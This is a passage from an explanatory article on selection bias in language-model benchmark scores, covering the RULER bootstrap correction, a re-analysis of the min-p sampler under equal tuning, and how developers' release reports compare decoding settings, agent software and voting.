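A much smaller $\tau$ would make SIREN's estimate more useful to someone who plans to deploy the best configuration. At $\tau = 0.01$, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. The rule then behaves almost like picking the winner, and its confidence intervals may become less reliable near ties. The overstatement on MMLU-Pro was also small in large part because the test had about a thousand law questions for reporting. With only 64 programming problems, most of a 2.6-point lead was luck.

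### RULER

Xu and colleagues correct the scores on a leaderboard without holding out any items. Their method, RULER, needs a table that shows how every model did on every task. It works as follows for the model in first place:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks from the benchmark, with replacement, and rank all the models on that sample.
2. Take the winner of the sample and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
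3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Scale the average down to account for the sample being smaller than the benchmark, and subtract it from the leader's published score.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. If the benchmark has $N$ tasks and each sample has $m$ tasks, the scaling factor is $\sqrt{m/N}$. Xu and colleagues set $m$ to $N^{0.9}$, rounded down. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, each sample has 268 tasks and the factor is 0.73. If the winners score 1.2 points higher on their samples than on the full benchmark, the correction is about 0.9 points.

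An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. It would treat small gaps in the published scores as real, even if they came from luck, and so underestimate the bias. An m-out-of-N bootstrap draws fewer tasks. These smaller samples are noisier, so small gaps determine the top model less often, and models that are nearly tied each rank first in some samples. If the samples are too small, however, they also hide real gaps.

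Xu and colleagues applied RULER to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which covered 173 combinations of model and agent software on 500 tasks. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and a third scored 78.8%. RULER's correction lowered both leaders' scores to 78.3%. The leaders ranked first in 31% and 29% of the samples, and the third entry in 26%. RULER put 13 entries in the leading group because the samples could not reliably separate them.

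The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. This is a reason for caution about small increases, but it doesn't show that those seven were luck. The correction applies to the leaders in the 2026 snapshot, which had different entries. The previous record holder's score was probably inflated too, so some of the inflation cancels when we subtract the old record from the new one.

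Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The table shows results for some of the 14.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Leader's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| Tau2-Bench, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% |
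| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| WildBench, requests from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% |

The number of tasks often affects the correction more than the number of entries does. The airline test has only seven entries, but its correction is more than three times as large as SWE-bench Verified's. The telecom test is as small as the retail test, but its leader is so far ahead that chance rarely changes which entry ranks first.

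### Checking the corrections

To check RULER, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, applied the correction and looked up the winner's score on the other half. Before correction, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high, averaged over the 14 benchmarks. Afterwards, the average size of the error was 0.73 points. The 2.38-point figure overstates the bias on the full benchmarks because each half had only half the tasks. By the square-root rule, the bias on the full benchmarks would be about 1.7 points.

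The results varied between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On the LiveBench instruction test, it fell from 7.8 to 3.2 points, so a large bias remained. On the airline test, the correction turned an overstatement of 4.4 points into an understatement of 1.6. The LiveBench and airline tests had only 25 tasks in each half.

Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks similar to SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true score. They compared RULER with three other ways to correct the winner's score. The first was the ordinary bootstrap, and the second was empirical Bayes, which pulls every model's score towards a common average. The third used repeated half-splits to estimate the winner's overstatement, rescaled that estimate to the full benchmark and subtracted it from the winner's score. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square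 error, which includes bias and random variation.

| Correction | Remaining bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| RULER | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Half-splits left the least bias, but the size of their correction varied more across simulated benchmarks, so RULER had a slightly smaller typical error. The remaining bias of both methods is small enough to be simulation noise. No correction reduced the typical error below 1.5 points. A corrected score is right on average, but it still depends on which tasks are in the benchmark.

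### From choosing models to choosing settings

The same calculation works for decoding settings if each column of the table holds one setting instead of one model. The evaluator draws whole rows, so every setting is scored on the same sampled items and she does not have to estimate the correlation between their errors separately.

The size of the correction will differ, however. The same items tend to be hard across settings of one model, which reduces selection bias, but the settings also tend to have similar true scores, which increases it. RULER's default sample size may be too large when competitors are very close. In simulations by Xu and colleagues with up to ten equally good competitors, it gave typical errors 8% to 18% higher than the best sample size. Smaller samples would have reduced those errors, but they do worse when one setting is clearly best. An evaluator who sweeps ten temperatures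 could report the correction for several sample sizes, as Xu and colleagues did for their leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, the first-place correction before averaging over the tie ranged from 1.1 points at the default size to 1.9 at a much smaller one.

Corrections for selection bias also need to account for randomness in the answers. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each law question at temperature 1.0 for each of five prompts, and 11.6% of the question-and-prompt pairs had both right and wrong answers. SIREN's 95% intervals still contained the target about 95% of the time, whether they were computed from one answer per question or the average of two. RULER works from the answers already in the table, and Xu and colleagues say that variation from generating new ones needs a separate assessment. Resampling the items captures some of this noise if the model answered each item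 independently, but it can't detect a problem that affected a whole run, such as a faulty server that lowered every score at one temperature.

If a developer picks the best setting separately for each benchmark, each score needs its own correction. The corrections assume a fixed list of settings. If someone tuned in stages, applying RULER to the last stage alone would not correct for luck in the earlier ones. The evaluator can instead repeat the whole search on part of the items and score its final choice on the rest. Zhang and colleagues did this for a prompt search, which they ran 20 times on different parts of the law questions. Repeating a sweep over fixed lists takes much less compute if the evaluator stores an answer for every combination of temperature and top-p.

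### Trials that nobody disclosed

None of these methods can correct for settings that the evaluator tried but left out of the table. Suppose she tries 100 equally good settings, each with 2 points of independent noise, and releases the results for the best four. The winner's score is about 5 points too high, but a correction that assumes she tried only four settings would remove only about 2 points. If she releases only the winner, the table has a single column, and RULER estimates no selection bias. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases that their method does not cover.

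Sample splitting has the same weakness if the evaluator tests on the held-out items several times and reports only the best result. Readers can't tell from the published score how many times she tested.

Someone else can get around the problem of hidden trials by running the published setting on new items, which can't have influenced the choice of setting. A lower score could mean that the new items are harder, so that person should also run the default setting on them. If the published setting beat the default by four points on the old items and by one point on the new ones, the best estimate of its real advantage is one point, with a margin of error that depends on the number of new items.

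## A published claim re-analysed with equal tuning: the min-p sampler

In 2025, three researchers at Stanford re-tested a well-known claim about decoding by giving every competing method the same tuning budget. The claim came from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which presented a rule called min-p as an alternative to top-p and reported that it made text both better and more varied, especially at high temperatures. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, as it did for roughly the top 1% of submissions.

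The re-analysis grew out of a failed attempt to improve on min-p. Schaeffer (2026) recalls in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* that a colleague spent three months on the problem and found that he could make almost any method look best if he didn't control for tuning. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then examined each line of evidence for min-p and concluded that none supported the claim.

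### How min-p works

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction $b$ of the top token's probability:

$$p_i \ge b \, p_{\max}$$

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three, which add up to 90%. Min-p at 0.1 sets the threshold at 8% and keeps only the first. Min-p is less strict when the model is less confident. If the top token had a probability of 20%, the threshold would fall to 2%, so min-p could keep more of the alternatives.

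By the softmax formula, min-p keeps a token if its logit is within $T \ln(1/b)$ of the highest logit, where $T$ is the temperature. With $b$ = 0.1, that is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 6.9 at temperature 3. Min-p therefore also keeps more tokens as the temperature rises, but often far fewer than top-p does. At high temperatures, top-p has to include much of the long tail of unlikely tokens to reach 90% of the total probability.

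In another example from the paper, a model finishes a sentence about rainbows, and the word "light" has a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1. At temperature 3 this drops to 34.4%. Top-p at 0.9 raises it only to 38.2%, so the model will usually pick a different word. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which raises "light" to 80.9%.

### What the original scores showed

Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers (rules for picking the next token) at fixed temperatures. These are their scores for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Basic sampling uses the temperature alone and removes no tokens.

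| Temperature | Basic | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Min-p's lead at temperature 1.5 is far too large to be luck, since the standard errors are about 1 to 1.5 points. But its score there is less than half of greedy decoding's. Someone who only wants correct answers would use a low temperature, where the samplers hardly differ. Between temperatures 0.05 and 0.5, the best score was 40.3% for min-p and 40.0% for top-p.

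On GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, Mistral 7B scored 24.6% with min-p at temperature 3 and 0.5% with top-p. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average. Min-p probably kept the model's output readable enough to contain an answer, but the answers were no better than guesses.

### Comparing the best of N settings

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger sweep on GSM8K. They tested nine models with up to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, each in a base version and an instruction-trained version. They compared basic sampling, top-p, min-p and top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. They ran each sampler at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six values of its own parameter (basic sampling has none) and three random seeds, for a total of nearly 32,000 runs. The sweep and a later repeat with different prompts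 took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

Basic sampling had 31 settings and each of the other samplers had 186, so comparing their highest scores would have put basic sampling at a disadvantage. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over seeds, then drew N settings at random for each sampler and kept the best score. They repeated the draw 150 times for every N from 1 to 100 and averaged the results. The resulting curve for each sampler shows the best score to expect from a given amount of tuning.

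Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, had proposed reporting this kind of curve for trained models. They calculate it with a formula instead of repeated draws:

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\left[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\right]$$

Here $F(v)$ is the share of tested settings that scored $v$ or less, and $F(v^-)$ is the share that scored less than $v$. Suppose five settings scored 20%, 30%, 38%, 39% and 40%. The expected score from one random setting is their average, 33.4%. With two draws, the probability that both score 39% or less is (4/5)², or 64%, so the probability that the best score is 40% is 36%. Weighting each score by its probability of being the best gives an expected best score of 37.3%.

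Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. The original formula has the same flaw as the shortcut for pass@k, since it lets the same setting be drawn twice. Averaging over the ten possible pairs of different settings gives 38.3% instead of 37.3%.

Dodge and colleagues showed that which model wins a comparison can depend on the tuning budget. They tried 50 random configurations each of a logistic regression and a neural network for text classification. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten configurations, and the neural network had the higher score for larger budgets. A researcher could have published either as the winner without reporting any false numbers. Readers would rarely have been able to tell, because only 10% of the 50 conference papers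 that Dodge and colleagues checked reported how many configurations the researchers had tried.

### What equal tuning did to min-p's lead

With equal tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues then pointed out that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied this format from the original project's notebook. When they repeated the sweep with standard prompts, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p now did better than the other samplers on the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

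Schaeffer and colleagues also subtracted the best score of any other sampler from min-p's best score, again with N settings each, and found that min-p matched or trailed the others. This test puts min-p at a disadvantage, because its best score comes from N settings and the best score among the other three samplers comes from up to 3N. Even if all four samplers were equally good, min-p would tend to come out slightly behind. Comparing the separate curves is fairer, because N is equal and selection bias therefore raises them all by similar amounts.

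Dodge and colleagues warn that an equal number of tries doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the ranges searched may suit one method better. Here the ranges came mostly from the original paper, and min-p's values stopped at 0.3. In an appendix to that paper, Mistral 7B scores 44.1% with min-p at 0.7, well above the 40.3% from the usual values. Stopping at 0.3 probably made little difference, since min-p at 0.3 reached 43.6%.

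A more important limitation is that the best score among N settings is a poor measure of performance at high temperatures. Eleven of the 31 temperatures are 1.0 or lower, so ten random settings include at least one of them about 99% of the time. Many of the models scored highest at low temperatures, where all the samplers behave alike, so min-p's large lead at 1.5 did not affect their results. The sweep shows which sampler gives the most accurate answers after tuning. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature first. For someone who has settled on temperature 2, perhaps to get more varied stories, their tables are more relevant than the sweep.

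The sweep also measured only accuracy, on a single benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues had also compared min-p and top-p at 20 settings each, plotting GSM8K accuracy under majority voting against the variety of the correct solutions. Min-p generally offered the better trade-off. They ran this comparison only on Mistral 7B, but they tuned both samplers equally, and the re-analysis did not repeat the comparison.

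### Selected scores in the judge-based table

Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge creative writing by another language model, openchat-3.5. The judge compared each sampler's output with output from basic sampling at temperature 1, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. The original table gave one win rate for min-p at temperature 1, 52.01%, and one for top-p, 50.07%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a different setting of min-p had scored 50.14% and a different setting of top-p 50.43%. The table had therefore shown the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p.

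A later revision of the original paper lists the results for all the settings. At temperature 1, there were three for each sampler:

| Min-p value | Win rate | Top-p value | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.43% | 0.98 | 50.43% |
| 0.05 | 52.01% | 0.95 | 50.22% |
| 0.10 | 50.14% | 0.90 | 50.07% |

(The re-analysis attributes the 50.14% to a min-p value of 0.01, but the full list has it at 0.1.)

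Min-p's published lead was 1.9 points. Comparing each sampler's best of three scores reduces the lead to 1.6 points, and comparing their averages reduces it to 0.6. The 95% confidence interval on each win rate is about ±3.7 points, so even the published lead was no evidence that min-p was better. Choosing a low score for top-p made the comparison unfair, but the larger problem was that the original table had no uncertainty estimates.

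The most impressive number in the table is a win rate of 56.5% for min-p at 0.1 and temperature 1.5. The full list includes a second run of the same setting with a different random seed, which scored 52.9%. The two runs average 54.7%, but the revised table still has only the higher score.

Min-p also had more chances to get a lucky result. Schaeffer and colleagues counted about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and more than ten times as many as for basic sampling. Suppose min-p, top-p and basic sampling had 20, 10 and 2 settings, all equally good, and each score had an independent standard error of 1.9 points. On average, luck alone would put min-p's best score only 0.6 points above top-p's but 2.5 points above basic sampling's, a lead as large as many that researchers publish.

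### Human ratings

In the original human study, 54 people rated sets of three short stories for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in every setting. They based this on a single statistical test that pooled all the ratings, including those for top-p at 0.1. At 0.1, top-p removes nearly all the alternatives at each step, and its stories scored only about 2 for diversity. The first version of the paper also left out the ratings for basic sampling, which made up a third of the data.

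Schaeffer and colleagues set aside the low-diversity settings and tested the rest separately, making 12 comparisons across two measures, three temperatures and two rival samplers. Min-p was significantly better at the 5% level in five of them. After a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, it was significantly better in only one, the comparison with basic sampling on quality at temperature 3.

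These results don't prove that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, though usually by less than half a point. But everyone rated the same three stories for each setting. The tests account for differences between readers, but they can't show whether a higher average came from a better sampler or a lucky set of stories.

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study. The software in the first study applied temperature after removing tokens, which reduces the differences between samplers, so they switched to software that applies temperature before removing them. They also used full-length stories and more common top-p values. At temperature 3, stories from min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8 for quality, compared with 1.2 for top-p at 0.9. This is good evidence that min-p can keep text coherent at temperatures where top-p fails, although the same min-p value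 scored higher, at 7.6, when the temperature was 1.

The case for using such high temperatures depends partly on a disputed diversity score. The paper reports that min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2 scored 7.8 for diversity, the highest in the study, and 6.0 for quality. A writer might accept the lower quality in return for more variety. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, however, the published data give a diversity score of 5.8, though the revised paper still reports 7.8. If 5.8 is correct, the same min-p value scores better on both measures at temperature 1.

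### Replies and later tests

Nguyen and colleagues met their critics twice and thank Schaeffer and Kazdan in the revised paper. They restored the missing ratings, changed top-p's figure from 50.07% to 50.43% and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They still conclude that min-p improves both quality and diversity. The critics suggest that all the samplers perform about the same after equal tuning, but say that confirming this would take more research and that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures.

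Nguyen and colleagues also report that the developers of Top-nσ, a newer sampler, replicated min-p's gains on GPQA and GSM8K at medium to high temperatures. For further outside support, they cite a creative-writing test by Ilya Gusev, in which min-p at temperature 1.5 scored 62 and basic sampling at temperature 1 scored 51.5. Both the sampler and the temperature changed, so this gap can't be credited to min-p alone. Ding, Li and colleagues, however, who introduce a competing sampler in *Min-k Sampling*, describe min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature, like top-k and top-p.

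*Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, built on the original claim by testing whether min-p would make language models' answers less alike. With min-p, 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7, and the paper concluded that more variety would have to come from changes in training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other decoding methods. He also claims that min-p does not increase diversity, but this goes too far, because the GSM8K sweep didn't measure diversity and the human ratings are too uncertain to rule out a small effect.

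A similar dispute has begun over p-less sampling, a method with no parameter of its own to tune, which was presented as an oral at ICLR 2026. The paper's main results compare p-less with other samplers, each at one default value. In a wider sweep on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, p-less scored 0.267, averaged over temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, compared with 0.264 for top-p at its best value. Schaeffer reports that in preliminary tests with equal tuning budgets, the differences between p-less and the other samplers largely disappear.

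## What developers' release reports show

Schaeffer and colleagues found scores that the min-p table had left out, which let them show that the table favoured one sampler. Companies that release language models rarely publish scores for the settings they rejected. Outsiders can sometimes see from a company's report that settings differ between benchmarks, or that one model had more attempts than its rivals, but they can seldom tell whether the company chose a setting after seeing its score.

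### Different settings for different benchmarks

Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, lists its decoding settings for many benchmarks. Its *GLM-5* model card (2026), the document published alongside the model, gives different temperature and top-p settings for different benchmarks. The table compares these settings with those in two later cards, *GLM-5.2-FP8* and *GLM-5.3*. Each cell gives the temperature, then top-p, and a dash means the card gives no setting. Terminus 2 and Claude Code are agent software, which developers also call harnesses.

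| Benchmark | GLM-5 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE and other reasoning tests | 1.0, 0.95 | 1.0, 0.95 | 1.0, 0.95 |
| SWE-bench (different versions) | 0.7, 0.95 | 1.0, 1.0 | – |
| Terminal-Bench with Terminus 2 | 0.7, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | – |
| Terminal-Bench with Claude Code | 1.0, 0.95 | 1.0, 0.95 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| CyberGym | 1.0, 1.0 | – | 1.0, 1.0 |
| DeepSWE | – | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.95, 1.0 |

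For GLM-5, Z.ai used two temperatures and two top-p values in all four combinations. The card does not explain the choices or state whether Z.ai tried other values.

If Z.ai had run all four combinations on every benchmark and published the best score for each, the inflation would have depended partly on the number of tasks. GLM-5 scored 43.2% in a single run of CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks about software vulnerabilities. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so picking the best of four equally good settings would inflate the score by at most about 1.3 points. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the best of four single runs could easily be 3 to 5 points too high.

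GLM-5 scored 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with two different kinds of agent software, even though the decoding settings also differed. Unless the effects of the software and the settings cancelled out, the settings mattered little on that test.

A developer may have several innocent reasons for using different settings for different benchmarks, such as following a recommendation. Unsloth's *GLM-5.1* guide, for people who run the model on their own machines, recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for most tasks, but a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 1.0 for Terminal-Bench. An evaluator who followed this advice would use special settings for one benchmark without having tried any others. The recommendation itself could still carry some selection bias.

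A benchmark's software may also have its own default temperature. Or a developer may have tuned the settings on separate coding tasks, in which case luck on the reported items did not affect the choice.

The 21 open-weight models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list give some support to these explanations. Temperatures for AIME'24 range from 0 to 0.7, and the number of answers per problem ranges from 1 to 64, but the settings follow a pattern. Seven of the eight models derived from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B use DeepSeek's own temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, and the eighth, MiniMath, has no listed settings. The three models tested at a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.8 share an evaluation package. Only LIMR has a temperature, 0.4, that no other listed model shares.

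Most of these developers therefore probably copied their temperature from a parent model or a software package rather than searching for one on the reported items. Their scores still aren't equally reliable, because the number of answers per problem ranges from 5 to 64 among the seven models with DeepSeek's settings. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of five has a standard error of 2.2 points and the average of 64 has one of 0.6. The list covers only one benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the developers changed their settings for others.

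Z.ai's later model cards show fewer differences in settings. Every temperature listed for GLM-5.2 is 1.0, and only top-p varies. The one odd value for GLM-5.3 is the temperature of 0.95 on DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks. It could come from a fine-grained search, but Z.ai usually uses a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, so someone may have swapped the two values. Either way, a temperature difference of 0.05 is too small to explain much of a score.

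### Choosing the best-scoring agent software

Z.ai's cards show more selection in the choice of agent software. FriendliAI's *GLM 5.1 FP8* page reproduces Z.ai's description of GLM-5.1, which has two rows for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and no decoding settings. One row gives scores with Terminus 2. The other, labelled "Best self-reported", lists different software for different models, such as Claude Code for GLM-5.1 and Codex for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.1 scored 63.5% with Terminus 2 and 69.0% with Claude Code.

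The *GLM-5.2-FP8* card has a similar pair of rows for Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Model | Terminus 2 | "Best Reported Harness" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 70.7% |

For all three models from other companies, the "best" score is lower than the Terminus 2 score. The row may be meant to show the best result with software other than Terminus 2. Readers who take the label literally will think that GLM-5.2 beats Claude Opus 4.8 by 3.8 points. It trails by 4.0 points with Terminus 2, and by 2.3 points when comparing each model's higher score.

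Z.ai published both GLM-5.2 scores, so readers can compare them. Hugging Face's *Add Terminal-Bench 2.1 evaluation results* page also records both scores and lists Claude Code as the software used for the higher one. Neither source gives the number of programs Z.ai tried.

The two GLM-5.1 scores in this table are the same as those Z.ai published for version 2.0 of the benchmark. Z.ai probably carried them over, which could make the newer model's improvement look larger or smaller than it is. Even small changes to a benchmark can affect scores. When Z.ai corrected ambiguous instructions in version 2.0, GLM-5's score rose by 4.5 points with one kind of software and 4.9 with the other.

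The comparison in the *GLM-5.3* card has a similar problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the card compares GLM-5.3's score using Claude Code (88.2%) with GLM-5.2's score using Terminus 2 (81.0%). GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% using Claude Code, which would reduce the gain from 7.2 points to 5.5. On DeepSWE, the score rose from 46.2% to 66.9%, but the time limit also rose from two hours to six. Extra time helped on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, where GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks within two hours and 130 within six.

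### Grok 3 and the missing consensus score

The best-known dispute about comparing models on unequal terms concerns voting. In February 2025, xAI announced in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held a week earlier. xAI said the score used its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", a voting method also called consensus@64.

xAI's chart compared Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which had a score of 86.6% without voting. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, lists the scores:

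| Model | One answer | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not shown |

Grok 3 scored 9.3 points below o3-mini-high when each model gave one answer per question, but 6.7 points above it when Grok 3 gave 64 answers and o3-mini-high still gave one. According to LatestLY, an OpenAI employee complained that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's consensus score.

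Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used". OpenAI had published charts that mixed single-answer and voting scores, but Tech Edition (2025) points out that those charts mainly compared OpenAI's own models. Data Phoenix adds that xAI gave the extra attempts to the model it was promoting, while OpenAI had given them to the older model. OpenAI's results showed o3-mini-high with one answer beating o1 with 64, and o1's extra attempts made that lead more convincing.

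Google took a similar approach to OpenAI's in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published in August 2025. Deep Think's score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came from a single attempt, while the rival models' scores, taken from the independent site MathArena, were the best of 32. Google disclosed this difference, which favoured the rivals.

Grok 3's lead came from producing 64 answers and taking a vote, and customers could not necessarily get those extra attempts. xAI told users to press a "Think" button for reasoning, but did not say that the button would do this. The problem is separate from selection bias, since nobody has shown that xAI chose 64 answers because that number scored well.

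An independent researcher later charted nearly every model's consensus score. This is a fairer comparison, though 64 answers from one model can take far more computation than 64 from another. Data Phoenix reports that some participants in the dispute considered any comparison unfair if it ignored the computing budget. For other tests, *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that both Grok 3 reasoning models beat o3-mini in mathematics, science and coding, using a "large but unspecified" amount of computation.

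### The launch tables of September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared their published tables. These are the scores on DeepSWE:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
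| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

DeepSWE has 113 problems, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, another DeepLearning.AI article. About two problems therefore separate the top three models, too few to rank them even if everyone had used the same procedure. Fable 5.1 is about nine problems behind the leader, but the companies tested their models separately, under conditions they only partly disclosed.

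The rivals' scores in each table came from several places. Google took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and took one score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from Anthropic's announcement. Meta used a mix of its own tests, leaderboards and other companies' figures. Google and Meta documented these sources in their methodology documents. Marie inferred the sources for OpenAI's table from matching numbers. One row repeats four scores from Anthropic's table in the same order and adds a fifth from Google.

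Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores if the test conditions match. He worries that a company may search many configurations for its new model and then compare the result with a rival's older score, perhaps one measured at a lower reasoning effort. This would be the unequal tuning described earlier. The tables don't show how many configurations anyone tried, so he can only warn that this is possible.

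Some of the discrepancies are too large for decoding settings to be a likely cause. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%, while Meta's lists them at 50.3% and 46.7%. Marie suggests differences in the benchmark version, agent software, tools, budgets or scoring. The *GLM-5.3* card supports benchmark version as an explanation. Z.ai used version 1.0.6, which includes a correction to the benchmark, and lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.8%, close to Meta's figure. Anthropic may have used an earlier version or stricter scoring.

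Agent software can also change a score by more than temperature did in any of the experiments described earlier. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard interface and 99.9% with different software. That 37-point difference is far larger than the 1.7 points separating the top three models on DeepSWE.

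The launch tables are good evidence of unequal or mismatched comparisons, but they provide almost no evidence about sampling. Marie complains that companies publish very little about their sampling strategies, prompts and tools. Without that information, nobody can tell from the tables whether temperature contributed to the differences.

### From temperature to effort and parallel attempts

Developers have gradually removed customers' access to the older decoding settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts neither. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting either one can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

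Customers of these models control the reasoning effort instead, though they can't turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has three effort levels (low, high and max), and Z.ai tells anyone trying to reproduce its benchmark scores to keep the default, max.

Choosing the best effort level usually involves less luck than choosing the best temperature. There are only a few levels, and more reasoning tends to improve performance, so an evaluator can name the highest level in advance without testing the others. An evaluator who tries three levels and keeps the best score still risks selection bias, especially if the highest level doesn't clearly win. If the three levels are equally good and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the bias averages about 1.7 points.

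Unequal effort is a more serious concern, because reasoning takes time and money. A company can run its own model at the highest reasoning setting and quote a rival's score from a lower one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* addresses this by using scores from the maximum reasoning setting for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 where they exist, and the best available reasoning results otherwise.

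Intermediary services can also ignore the settings an evaluator chooses. OpenRouter (2026), which forwards requests to many model providers, ignored one of its two controls for Claude's reasoning effort until June 2026. It also ignores temperature and top-p on Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. An evaluator who tried five temperatures on that model through OpenRouter would have run the same setting five times without knowing it. If she then published the best score, the difference between it and the average would have been due entirely to chance.

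A developer can also use more computation by running several attempts in parallel and voting or selecting among them. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* reports pass@1 scores, and its "single attempt" results exclude majority voting and parallel computation. Google used the default sampling settings unless it noted otherwise. If it followed this rule, it could not have picked a temperature for each benchmark without disclosing the change. Google averaged results over several trials on smaller benchmarks, but the general description does not give the number of trials. Scores for rival models mostly come from those models' developers, who may have followed different rules.

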